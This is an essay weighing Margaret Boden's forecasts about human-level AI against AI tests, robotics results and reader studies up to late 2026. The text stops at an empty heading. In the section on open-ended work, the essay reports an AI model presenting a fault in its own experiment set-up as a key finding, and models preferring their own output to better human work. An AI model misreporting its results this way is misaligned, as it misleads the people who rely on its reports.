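# Margaret Boden's skepticism about human-level AI and the singularity, and how it has held up

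## What Boden predicted, and how to score it

Margaret Boden (1936–2025) was a British cognitive scientist who wrote about artificial intelligence (AI) for half a century, mainly for what it could teach people about the human mind. She had studied medical sciences, philosophy and psychology, and joined the University of Sussex as a philosophy lecturer in 1965. According to the University of Sussex's *Obituary* (2025), she was central to setting up its Cognitive Studies Programme in the early 1970s and was founding dean of the school that followed it. She was never a strong programmer. Mike Sharples, a former colleague, wrote in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden* that her great contribution was to show that AI is a working model of thought and creativity as well as a powerful technology.

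Boden thought that a machine could in principle match the human mind, but that nobody was close to building one. She therefore regarded the singularity, the proposed moment when machines become more intelligent than humans and go on to improve themselves, as an illusion. She made her main statements on the subject between 1977 and 2018, before chatbots made language models famous, so they are a fair test of her foresight.

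### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, working together. Boden also called it human-level AI, and she counted language, creativity, vision, motivation and emotion among those abilities. Neither a program that beats everyone at chess nor a collection of separate programs that each do one job well is AGI. Superhuman AI (ASI) would surpass human intelligence in every area. Believers in the singularity expect AGI to lead to ASI, because a machine as clever as its designers could design a cleverer one.

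In symbolic AI, the older approach, programmers write knowledge and rules into the machine explicitly. A medical program, for example, might have a rule linking certain symptoms to a certain bacterium. In deep learning, engineers instead train neural networks, which are many layers of simple connected units, to find patterns in data at several levels. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text, and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. The programs Boden described in 1977 were largely symbolic. By the time of her 2016 book, a deep-learning system had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go.

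### What she said in 1977

Boden made her name in AI with *Artificial Intelligence and Natural Man* (1977), which was one of the first books to survey the whole field and contained no computer code. Forty years later, she told the science writer Claire O'Connell that the book explained what many programs could and could not do, why, and what changes might one day remove their limits (O'Connell, 2017, *AI hype prompts awareness of human side*).

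That is a recollection and may flatter her, but a text of the time supports it. In *Social implications of intelligent machines* (1977), an article for engineers that she drew from the book's chapter 15, Boden described a field that had lost its early confidence. Her example was the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but by 1962 was stressing how mediocre chess programs were. Boden attributed much of the difficulty to knowledge. A program that knows a great deal has to find the piece it needs without trying every combination, and the number of combinations grows very rapidly as the knowledge grows. She passed on a prediction that by 2000 a chip running 20 million instructions a second would cost one dollar, but added that intelligent machines in everyday use would also need better programming languages and better-organised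 knowledge.

Most of the dates in the article come from a Delphi exercise, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts expected flexible industrial and agricultural robots by 1980, commercial speech understanding by 1983, and automatic tutors and a prototype legal adviser by 1988. They expected a domestic robot in 1995 and automatic interviewers for psychiatric patients by 2000. Boden remarked in a parenthesis that these predictions "tend to underestimate the difficulties involved", but she offered no alternative dates.

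Boden gave reasons for her doubts. Speech programs of the 1970s coped only with a tiny vocabulary and unnatural pauses between words. Normal speech is a continuous stream, so a listener has to divide it into words to understand it, but finding the divisions already depends on understanding. The experts' household robot, which was supposed to clear a littered floor, faced a similar problem with sight. Boden thought a robot might "fairly soon" recognise a waste-paper bin in the wrong place and put it back by the desk, provided the room was otherwise unnaturally tidy and the furniture of a uniform type.

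Another of her examples concerned judgment. PLANNER, a programming language of the period, let a program pursue a goal by trying any routine that seemed to fit. If the goal were to stop a baby screaming, the program might hit the baby, because the knowledge that hitting hurts babies may be stored inside the hitting routine, where the program accesses it only when it runs the routine. Boden treated this as a practical software problem that better design could fix. A newer language, CONNIVER, allowed a program to list its options and criticise them before acting.

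Despite her skepticism, Boden wrote respectfully about MYCIN, a program of the day that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It held question-and-answer sessions of about 20 minutes and agreed with human experts in 75% of cases. It could also explain its reasoning, which allowed doctors to dispute it. She expected increasingly intelligent machines to come into public use. She also wrote that a sufficiently complex mechanism is "in principle capable" of producing human qualities such as subjectivity, purpose and choice.

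In the article, Boden discussed particular applications and their social effects. She doubted the timing of the Delphi forecasts but set no date for a machine that equals people in every area, so it would be wrong to read "not this century" back into the article.

### The books between

Over the next three decades, Boden was interested mainly in AI as psychology. Academia Europaea's *Margaret Boden*, a list of her publications, includes *Computer Models of Mind* (1988), on computational theories in psychology, and *The Creative Mind* (1990), in which she argued that computer models can help explain human creativity. *Mind as Machine* (2006) is a two-volume history of cognitive science of some 1,300 pages. In 2008–09 she sat on a panel on the long-term future of AI convened by the AAAI, the field's main professional association. She had already spent years writing the history of earlier enthusiasm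 for AI when talk of the singularity spread in the following decade.

### The forecasts of 2015 to 2018

Boden summarised her mature position in a talk at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The abstract is undated, but the organisers mention in it a "recent" conference in Puerto Rico that took place in January 2015. In *Human-level AI*, Boden named three obstacles: relevance, her word for the human sense of which facts matter in a situation; the lack of a semantic web, meaning an internet whose contents carry labels that machines can interpret; and the difficulty of computer vision. She concluded that AGI was not on the horizon and might never arrive, and that "No AGI means no Singularity." The writer Calum Chace, who was in the audience, described the talk in *Professor Margaret Boden's talk at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risks*. He took her main message to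 be that anyone expecting AGI within the next century would be disappointed, although she insisted that it was feasible in principle.

Her fullest statement is the book *AI: Its Nature and Future* (2016). She wrote that AGI "isn't within sight" (p. 56) and later that it was "as far away as ever" (p. 72). She concluded that "the S-skeptics are right" (p. 153), meaning the skeptics about the singularity, but allowed that she "may be wrong" (p. 154).

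In June 2016 her publisher asked Boden about human-level AI for Oxford University Press's *On the Singularity, emotions, and computer consciousness*. She answered that it was possible in principle, but that in practice "it probably won't" happen, because the project was too difficult and too expensive. Computing power and storage would certainly increase, she said, but that would not be enough. Truly human-level AI would need "a complete theoretical understanding of all aspects of human psychology". This condition is much stronger than anything in the 1977 article, and riskier, because a single machine that reached human level without such a theory would refute it. She called existing AI "very narrow", a set of many intelligences each good at one thing, and thought most researchers had given up on general AI. She called the singularity "nonsense". She declined to take a side on whether a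 computer could have conscious experience, because nobody understands what such experience is even in people.

The following March she wrote in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence* (2017) that AGI was "still a pipe dream". It might come "one of these days", but not in the foreseeable future. She made a bolder claim in the same article about machines as companions for elderly people. An AI system might pick up some emotions from a person's words, voice or face, but it would "never be able to match an appropriate human response", and any sympathy it voiced would be "literally meaningless". Even so, she expected AI to make reliable legal advice cheap, help with incurable diseases, displace professionals, erode privacy and perhaps select military targets by itself.

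Her most exact forecast dates from September 2017, when she told O'Connell that some people's expectation of AGI by 2030, then 13 years away, was "nonsense in my humble opinion". She also doubted that AGI, "never mind ASI", would arrive within this century. She said people did not realise how rich and subtle human thinking is. She made an exception for creativity, which she thought computers had already shown when the Go program AlphaGo found moves that had eluded human players.

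Boden's remark that most invites comparison with today's chatbots comes from a Sussex profile of January 2018, *It is "sheer fantasy" to think AI will ever match an intelligent human* (Bealing, 2018). The headline is broader than what she said. She called it "sheer fantasy" to think that an intelligent, educated person could ever talk with a machine "in a rich and subtle way" about the things people care about. She was milder about AI that surpasses humans across the board, saying only that she would not be surprised if it never came. She also told Bealing that recent advances were technical rather than theoretical. Engineers finally had the computing power to exploit ideas from the 1980s, while many problems from the 1950s and 1960s remained unsolved.

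That autumn she told the *British Academy Review* that she did not think robots would be intelligent enough to take over, and that in any case "They don't want anything, they do what they are designed to do." She added that they might solve a problem in a way that does not suit the people who set it. She knew of no program that could write good poetry. Language programs used canned phrases or statistics about which words occur together, and "don't understand language at all". She doubted that any system of the time could see what was special about David Beckham's 1996 goal from inside his own half, let alone describe it.

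The strength of her language varies over these four years, from saying AGI "may" never come, to saying it "probably won't", to saying it might come one day but not this century. These differences seem to reflect variation between conversations more than a change of mind. Her published prose deserves the most weight, followed by her quoted answers, and then a listener's summary such as Chace's.

### Four kinds of claim

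Boden's predictions can't be scored numerically, because she gave no probabilities to compare with what happened. "Probably won't" could mean a 60% or a 95% chance that something won't happen. We can only ask what would show each claim to be right or wrong, and the answer depends on the kind of claim.

Some of Boden's statements describe AI at the time she spoke, and should be judged against the systems of that year. She said in 2016 that AI was "very narrow", and in 2018 that she knew of no program writing good poetry. A good poem by a machine in 2026 does not make the 2018 remark false, though it may show that the remark was a poor guide to what was coming. "As far away as ever" is harder to score because it is worded as a description, but only the eventual arrival of AGI could reveal how far away it was.

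In other claims, Boden identifies an obstacle that she considers hard to overcome, such as relevance, vision or the need for a theory of psychology. Later systems are the right evidence for judging these claims, and how they overcame the obstacle matters as well as whether they did. If AI came to handle relevance only after decades of effort, she was still right that it was difficult. If it did so a few years after she spoke, through more data and computing power, she misjudged both how hard the problem was and what it would take to solve it.

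Boden made few dated forecasts, which are the easiest kind to score. AGI in 2029 would refute both her 2030 claim and her doubts about this century, but neither can be confirmed until its period ends. A forecast of "never" can be refuted by one clear counterexample but can't be confirmed, however many years pass without one. "The foreseeable future" is less precise, though a forecast in those terms would be hard to defend if AGI came within ten or fifteen years. The fair standard for all these forecasts is Boden's own demanding idea of AGI. A system that excels at mathematics but cannot find its way around a kitchen would not meet it.

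Her philosophical claims should not be scored, because no experiment settles whether a mechanism can have subjectivity, whether a machine wants anything, or whether its condolences mean something. Nor should they be used to rescue a failed forecast. Boden called the idea of a machine conversing richly and subtly "sheer fantasy". If a machine does so, that forecast has failed, even if the machine understands nothing. In 2018 she said that language programs relied on word statistics and understood nothing. The first claim can be checked, but the second depends partly on what understanding is.

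Twelve of her claims are specific enough to set out with the evidence that would bear on them.

| Date and source | Claim | Kind | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, *Social implications of intelligent machines* | Experts' dates for robots, tutors and speech programs "tend to underestimate the difficulties" | Dated forecast | Products arriving well after the dates of 1980 to 2000 | Products on general sale by those dates |
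| 1977, *Social implications of intelligent machines* | A complex enough mechanism can have subjectivity, purpose and choice | Philosophical | Argument only | Argument only |
| About 2015, Boden | Relevance and computer vision are key obstacles to human-level AI | Obstacle | Persistent failures on unfamiliar situations and scenes | Reliable, human-level handling of both soon after the talk |
| 2016, *AI: Its Nature and Future*, p. 56 | AGI "isn't within sight" | Description | No method of 2016 leading to AGI without major new ideas | AGI growing directly out of methods already in use in 2016 |
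| 2016, *AI: Its Nature and Future*, p. 153 | "The S-skeptics are right" | Forecast without a deadline | AI progress that continues to depend on people | Machines that surpass humans across the board and improve themselves |
| 2016, Oxford University Press | Computing power is not enough; human-level AI needs a complete theory of psychology | Obstacle | Progress stalling despite more computing power | Human-level abilities without any such theory |
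| March 2017, Robohub | AI will "never" match an appropriate human response to emotion | Forecast without a deadline | People preferring human replies when they do not know the source | People rating AI replies as highly, or higher, under the same conditions |
| March 2017, Robohub | A machine's words of sympathy are "literally meaningless" | Philosophical | Argument only | Argument only |
| September 2017, O'Connell | AGI by 2030 is "nonsense" | Dated forecast | No AGI, in her sense, by the end of 2030 | AGI by then |
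| September 2017, O'Connell | AGI is doubtful this century | Dated forecast | No AGI by 2100 | AGI at any earlier date |
| January 2018, Bealing | Rich, subtle conversation between a machine and an educated person is "sheer fantasy" | Forecast without a deadline | Educated people finding long conversations with AI shallow or incoherent | Educated people sustaining such conversations and judging them rich |
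| Autumn 2018, British Academy Review | She knows of no AI program that writes good poetry | Description | Weak machine poetry in 2018 | Good poems by a program of that date |

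## Test results on language, common sense, reasoning and vision

Boden based her forecasts on a technical argument in chapters 2 to 4 of *AI: Its Nature and Future*. She thought programs lacked a sense of relevance, did not grasp what words mean, reasoned poorly and could not cope with an untidy physical world. Tests up to late 2026 bear on all four claims, though not equally well.

### Relevance and the frame problem

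The frame problem was originally a puzzle for logicians. In 1969 the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes pointed out that a robot's plans depend on what an action leaves unchanged as well as on what it changes. Moving a box does not alter the color of the walls or shut the door, but a machine that works by strict logic cannot assume this unless its programmers have said so, and the list of such facts is endless. Boden used the term more broadly, for any failure to take account of implications that people assume without stating. In her Cambridge talk, she called relevance "a conceptual version of the frame problem".

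She illustrated it with a sum about picking blackberries (p. 43). If a young man can pick ten pounds in an hour and a young woman can pick eight, how much will they pick in an hour if they go together? Adding the figures gives 18 pounds, but anyone who knows what young people are like will doubt it. The two may show off and pick more, or, more probably, take an interest in each other and pick a good deal less. The question doesn't mention flirting, so the reader has to think of it and then judge that it matters more than the arithmetic.

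Some of the missing knowledge is so obvious that people rarely state it, such as that string can pull an object but cannot push it (p. 55). Boden's other example came from Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue asked for two of Jesus's disciples whose names are both top-ten baby names and end in the same letter. Watson found the answer, Matthew and Andrew. The human champion found it too, after first thinking of "James and Judas" and rejecting it because he did not think Judas was a popular baby name (p. 67). Boden thought Watson could not make that kind of judgment.

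In 2016 the obvious way to give computers common-sense knowledge was to write it down. Programmers built ontologies, formal inventories of the kinds of things in the world and the relations between them. In the CYC project, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, people entered the facts of everyday life one by one in a logical language. The semantic web would have spread this work among everyone who published a web page. They would have added labels marking, for example, one string of letters as a person's name and another as that person's employer.

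### Learning background knowledge from text

LLMs acquire this knowledge from ordinary pages without labels. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that follows, so the penalty is about 0.7 when *p* is 0.5 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. The training program adjusts the network's connections slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of words.

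A network whose connections reflect how string behaves will give a high probability to "move" as the last word of "He pushed on the string, but the box didn't move", and so incur a small penalty. The rule doesn't have to be written down anywhere, because many stories, manuals and jokes depend on it. Similarly, a network can learn from what people have written about Judas that parents are unlikely to name a baby after him.

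Boden knew of two ideas behind today's LLMs, next-word prediction and attention. She described networks that predict the next word (pp. 34, 89), and her references include a 2015 paper by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Before producing each word of a translation, their network scored every word of the original sentence, converted the scores into weights that add up to one, and combined the original words in those proportions. The network thus learned to estimate which words were relevant to which, a technique called attention. It was a rudimentary mechanism for relevance, and few people in 2016 guessed how far it could be developed. In 2017 researchers at Google built the transformer, the design LLMs now use, entirely around it.

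### Tests of common sense and distraction

The blackberry puzzle is now a poor test because it has been in print for ten years and may be in models' training data. It also has no single right answer. On a school arithmetic test the answer is 18, and an answer about flirting would be marked wrong. Researchers have therefore written new questions in which the common-sense answer differs more clearly from the arithmetic one.

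*SimpleBench* (2024), created by the presenter of the YouTube channel AI Explained, contains over 200 multiple-choice questions that need no specialist knowledge. In one of them, a cook adds several batches of ice cubes to a frying pan over a few minutes while an egg is frying in it, and the question asks how many whole cubes remain. The question gives figures that could be used to calculate a total, but the realistic answer is none, because the hot pan would melt the ice. Nine human testers averaged 83.7%, though so small a sample can't fix the human level precisely. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model at the launch, scored 41.7%, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4%. A gap that Boden would have recognised had mostly closed in about a year.

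In the reverse case, distraction, the text includes a fact that does not matter. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, added remarks to school arithmetic problems that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis still count, so the total is 190, but some models subtracted five. Across the models tested, scores fell by up to 65%, and o1-preview's score fell from about 95% to 77%. This was good evidence for Boden in 2024, but the models tested are now several generations old, and even then the strongest of them had a much smaller fall.

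A third kind of test gives no instructions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar video games in which the player must work out by acting which objects matter, what the rules are and how to win. Boden's argument implies that a machine should do badly here, because nobody has told it what to attend to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's 2026 model of that name scored 99.9%. The games contain far less than a kitchen or an office, so they leave out most of the irrelevant things a player might otherwise have to ignore, but it is hard to argue that relevance is still an obstacle in settings of that size.

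Boden was right that relevance was a central difficulty for the AI of her day, but she misjudged what would reduce it. Most of the improvement came from the statistical learning she thought insufficient, and little came from ontologies or a labelled web.

### Language and meaning

Boden held that generating text is harder for a machine than processing it (pp. 57–58). That was reasonable given the field she surveyed. A program can use keywords to sort or search documents, but to write, it has to choose what to say, put it in order and find grammatical sentences for it, and at the time engineers handled these as separate problems. An LLM uses the same network to do all of this and to read the question, and it produces its answer one word at a time. Fluent prose was among the first things LLMs did well, and getting the content right took longer.

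She also wrote that programs did not grasp meaning, and called this an empirical point (pp. 38–39), so better programs could overturn it. Tests can settle whether a program uses words correctly in new circumstances, for example by having it answer questions about a new document or act on an instruction. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The company describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records and drafting summaries of its research in an email. To update a record correctly, a program has to connect the phrase "new address" with a particular piece of text and a particular box on the screen. GPT-6 Astra failed more than a quarter of the time on OSWorld 2.0, but a misplaced click can cause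 a failure as easily as a misread sentence.

Test scores can't settle whether a program means anything by its words. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook, well enough to satisfy everyone outside. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding, however good the answers. Someone persuaded by him won't accept OSWorld scores as evidence of understanding. But Boden made an empirical claim, which was broadly true of the programs of 2016 and is false of those of 2026.

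### Deep learning and deduction

Boden's judgments about reasoning have held up worst of all her technical judgments. She wrote that deep learning "isn't the answer" (p. 50) and that neural networks were unsuited to deduction (p. 89), in which each step has to follow strictly from earlier ones. She had good grounds, because the networks of the time passed their input through a fixed number of layers and then answered, so they did the same amount of work on an easy question as on a hard one. A proof may need thousands of steps, and a single step that is only approximately right ruins it. Boden thought progress would take "new paradigms", or hybrids that joined neural networks to symbolic AI.

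The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last remaining problem that no earlier AI had solved.

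Correct answers do not quite prove that a model deduced them, because it can sometimes spot a pattern and guess the right number. Proofs checked in Lean remove that doubt, because Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by explicit rules from axioms or from results already proved. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs, each with a Lean version, of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

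The statement is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both are sums with an enormous number of terms. The determinant's minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can calculate it quickly even for a big table. The permanent has no minus signs, so that shortcut fails. The new proofs show that no other shortcut works either, because the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. Proving this is an almost purely deductive task, since it requires ruling out every possible method.

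A defender of Boden can reply that these systems are the hybrids she asked for. Lean is a very pure form of symbolic AI. Training for reasoning was also a real addition to next-word prediction. The model writes out its working before it answers, a program checks the answer, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, measured the effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company took a model trained only to predict text and rewarded it for correct answers in the right format. Its score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Writing out the working also gets round the limit set by a model's fixed number of layers, because each written step becomes input for the next.

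The reply has some force against anyone who thinks next-word prediction alone produced these results, but it is a weaker defense of Boden. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, but the network has to find it, and nobody programmed the rules of inference into the network. The extra training was not really a new paradigm either, since reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards, was decades old and AlphaGo had used it to master Go. The claim that neural networks are unsuited to deduction is false when they can write out their steps and are rewarded for correct answers. The claim that deep learning "isn't the answer" survives in a weaker form, since deep learning did need these additions.

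### Vision and dexterity

Boden's doubts about vision (pp. 39–42) concerned the understanding of diagrams and three-dimensional space, where a viewer must work out from a flat image what lies behind what and how the scene would look from elsewhere. Deep learning was already good at naming the objects in a photograph in 2016. Her example for dexterity was folding a satin dress. Satin slides and has no fixed shape, so whoever folds it must keep judging how it will move next.

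Models have improved fastest with images on a screen. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can locate a particular button or menu item, often a very small one, in a high-resolution screenshot of professional software. When Kaixin Li and colleagues published the test in 2025, the best model scored 18.9%. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7%, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*. These scores are evidence about how well models read diagrams, at least practical ones, but they have little bearing on three-dimensional space, because a software window is flat, evenly lit and designed to help people find things in it.

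Robots provide the better test of the satin dress. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described a model that turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. It learned from human demonstrations, then from people who corrected its mistakes, and then from its own practice. A robot using the model folded unfamiliar laundry in a home new to it for more than two hours without interruption. In other trials it made espresso drinks for 13 hours. It is far more capable than the robots of 2016, and this progress too came from deep learning. But it came three decades after the Delphi experts' date for a domestic robot. Folding shirts is also a narrower skill than a person's ability to pick up a satin dress, notice that it is damp and hang it up instead. Boden's skepticism has held up better in this area than in mathematics.

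### Work that has no answer key

Nearly all these scores come from tasks that a computer can mark, and such tasks leave out much of what Boden meant by relevance. The writer of a benchmark question has already decided what the problem is and which facts the solver will need, which people at work have to decide for themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) adds that benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than by what people can do, and that developers sometimes train a model towards the test. In one batch of benchmark reviews, Epoch judged three benchmarks flawed, verified one, and lacked the information to judge four more, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

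Even sound scores can mislead when read as a measure of general ability. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These indices rank models against one another, not against humans. Models also become harder to measure as they improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) note in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

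Epoch's staff gave six models 11 realistic tasks from their own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees. In October 2026 the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it.

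One failure resembles the examples in Boden's book. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It saw that figure but reported it as a key finding about the models' abilities, when it was a fault in the set-up. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, put so much into the chart that it was hard to understand, whereas Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple one. In both cases the model had the information it needed but misjudged what mattered. The same model could prove a hard theorem and still miss something a careful research assistant would probably have caught.

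A month later, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking a model to check itself would not fix these problems.

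These few tasks come from one organisation with exacting tastes, and a capable new employee might fail some of them too. Models are also improving at such work. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. In the November round, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But part of the relevance problem remains ten years after Boden's book, and it is most visible in open-ended work, where nobody has specified in advance which facts are relevant.

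## Human judgments of AI creativity and sympathy

A poem or a letter of condolence has no single correct answer, so the evidence on AI creativity and sympathy has to come from readers. This evidence fits Boden's own standard. In *AI: Its Nature and Future*, she wrote that hopes of AGI are "illusory" if AI cannot model language, creativity and emotion (p. 57). She was asking there whether machines could appear to have these abilities, which she separated from whether they really have them. Experimenters can measure that appearance by hiding the source of a text and asking people what they think of it.

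### Three types of creativity

Boden had most influence on the subject of creativity. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson, in *Margaret Boden Obituary* (2025), credited her with defining the field of computational creativity. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence* (1998), Boden defined a creative idea as one that is novel, surprising and valuable. The idea may be new only to the mind that has it, which she called psychological creativity, or new in all of history, which she called historical creativity. A child who notices unaided that 1 + 3 + 5 makes a square number is creative in the psychological sense, even though the ancient Greeks already knew this.

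Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Boden's example was Jape, a program that made riddles from nine sentence patterns and a store of facts about the sound, spelling and meaning of words. It called a depressed train "a low-comotive". Exploratory creativity works within the rules of a style. One set of formal rules for Frank Lloyd Wright's Prairie houses generates all the ones he designed and others he never drew. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that the old rules excluded. Some image-making programs of the 1990s did this by letting random mutations lengthen their code, until the new pictures looked nothing like even their immediate predecessors.

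Boden thought exploratory creativity was the easiest kind for AI (pp. 68–71), because an expert can write down the rules of a style and let a program search the possibilities they allow. One program that improvised in the style of Charlie Parker depended heavily on the expertise of its programmer, an accomplished jazz saxophonist who knew which of Parker's motifs to include. She considered combinational creativity rare in machines because any program can pair two ideas at random, but few of the pairs are relevant enough to be worth having. She thought transformational creativity was possible but depended on human criteria of value, since most broken rules lead to rubbish.

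### Poetry and fiction without the author's name

Boden took reader experiments seriously. She reported tests in which Kim Binsted, who wrote the riddle program Jape, compared its riddles with those in joke books. Children found the published jokes funnier, but the difference disappeared once Binsted removed the riddles from Jape's weakest patterns. Boden thought this adjustment was reasonable, because a joke book also contains only what its author found funny.

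Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had ChatGPT 3.5 imitate ten well-known poets for *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), and used the first poems it produced. When 1,634 people tried to tell these from poems by the poets themselves, they were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. On average they rated the AI poems higher, but they gave lower ratings to poems they believed AI had written.

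Most of these readers were not experts, and Porter and Machery suspected that they liked the AI poems because the poems were easier to follow. A T. S. Eliot poem can look like a mistake to someone reading it for the first time in an online survey. The result is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT 3.5 could appear to write good poetry, which is the standard Boden had set, but poor evidence that it actually wrote any.

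In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025), expert readers preferred human writing until the AI was trained further on the work of the author it was imitating. The researchers had three leading AI models and writers from graduate creative-writing programs imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 159 readers, some of them experts, compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the odds of an expert preferring the AI passage for its writing were 0.13 times the odds of preferring the human one. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, that figure rose to 1.87, and the experts' preference for the AI passages was much stronger when they judged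 fidelity to the author's style.

This is exploratory creativity of the kind that Boden expected to come first, but she was wrong about the method. The network learned the 50 authors' motifs from their books, so nobody had to list them as the saxophonist had listed Parker's. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, accepted that lesser examples of AI creativity "already abound" but doubted that anyone would in practice engineer a new Shakespeare. The passages are convincing, but they do not settle that doubt because they are short and imitate the styles of established authors.

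### Many users, similar ideas

People who judge AI-assisted texts one at a time can miss how similar the texts are to one another. For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser had 293 people write very short stories. Some wrote unaided, and others could ask GPT-4 for one idea or up to five. The 600 people who judged the stories rated those by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty than those by unaided writers. But the stories written with AI's help resembled one another more than the unaided stories did.

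Using different models doesn't necessarily restore the variety. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models from competing companies for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, using settings meant to encourage variety. Nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. People answering quickly might well choose a river too.

These findings support Boden's view of combinational creativity. LLMs easily find apt comparisons, which she thought was the hardest part, but they tend to give different users the same ones. A metaphor may therefore be new to the person who asked for it without being new to the world.

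### Producing ideas and judging them

In the 1998 article, Boden argued that producing new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. She pointed to AM, a mathematical discovery program with built-in rules about what is interesting, which generated far more useless items than powerful ones and often misjudged their value. Galleries around the world showed work by AARON, Harold Cohen's drawing program, but AARON could not review a drawing and improve it.

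Her explanation was that people cannot easily say what they value. Recognising a Bach fugue is easier than explaining what is good about it, and explaining what is good about an unfamiliar kind of music is harder still. Tastes also change, and Bach was out of favour in some periods. She saw no reason in principle why a program could not criticise its own ideas, but she thought programmers would first have to express the relevant values clearly enough to build them in.

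Developers have since found a way to train models on human values without putting those values into words. They show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, train a second network to predict these choices, and reward the main model for answers that the second network scores highly. Learning from examples replaced the explicit statement that Boden thought necessary, as it did for common sense.

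AI has not assessed ideas well enough to refute Boden's claim. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 specialists in language processing to propose research projects and had an LLM propose others on the same topics. They put all the proposals into a similar style to hide their source, and 79 specialists reviewed them. The reviewers rated the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, against 4.84 for the human ones. The model was much worse at assessing ideas. Its best attempt at telling good proposals from bad agreed with the reviewers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated were distinct.

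The human reviewers were little better as judges, agreeing with one another only 56% of the time. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), a follow-up by the same three researchers, suggests that the reviewers had also overrated the AI ideas. Each of 43 specialists received a randomly assigned idea, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper on it. New reviewers, who also didn't know whether the ideas came from humans or AI, rated the papers. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas moved ahead on several measures.

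Boden's claim is consistent with this experiment, but it should be broader. For experts as well as AI, producing a research idea that sounds original is easier than knowing whether it will work. The experiment used models from 2024, and their successors do far better research. But Epoch found in November 2026 that current models preferred their own output to better human work, so the weakness in judgment has persisted through several generations of models.

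### A new algorithm

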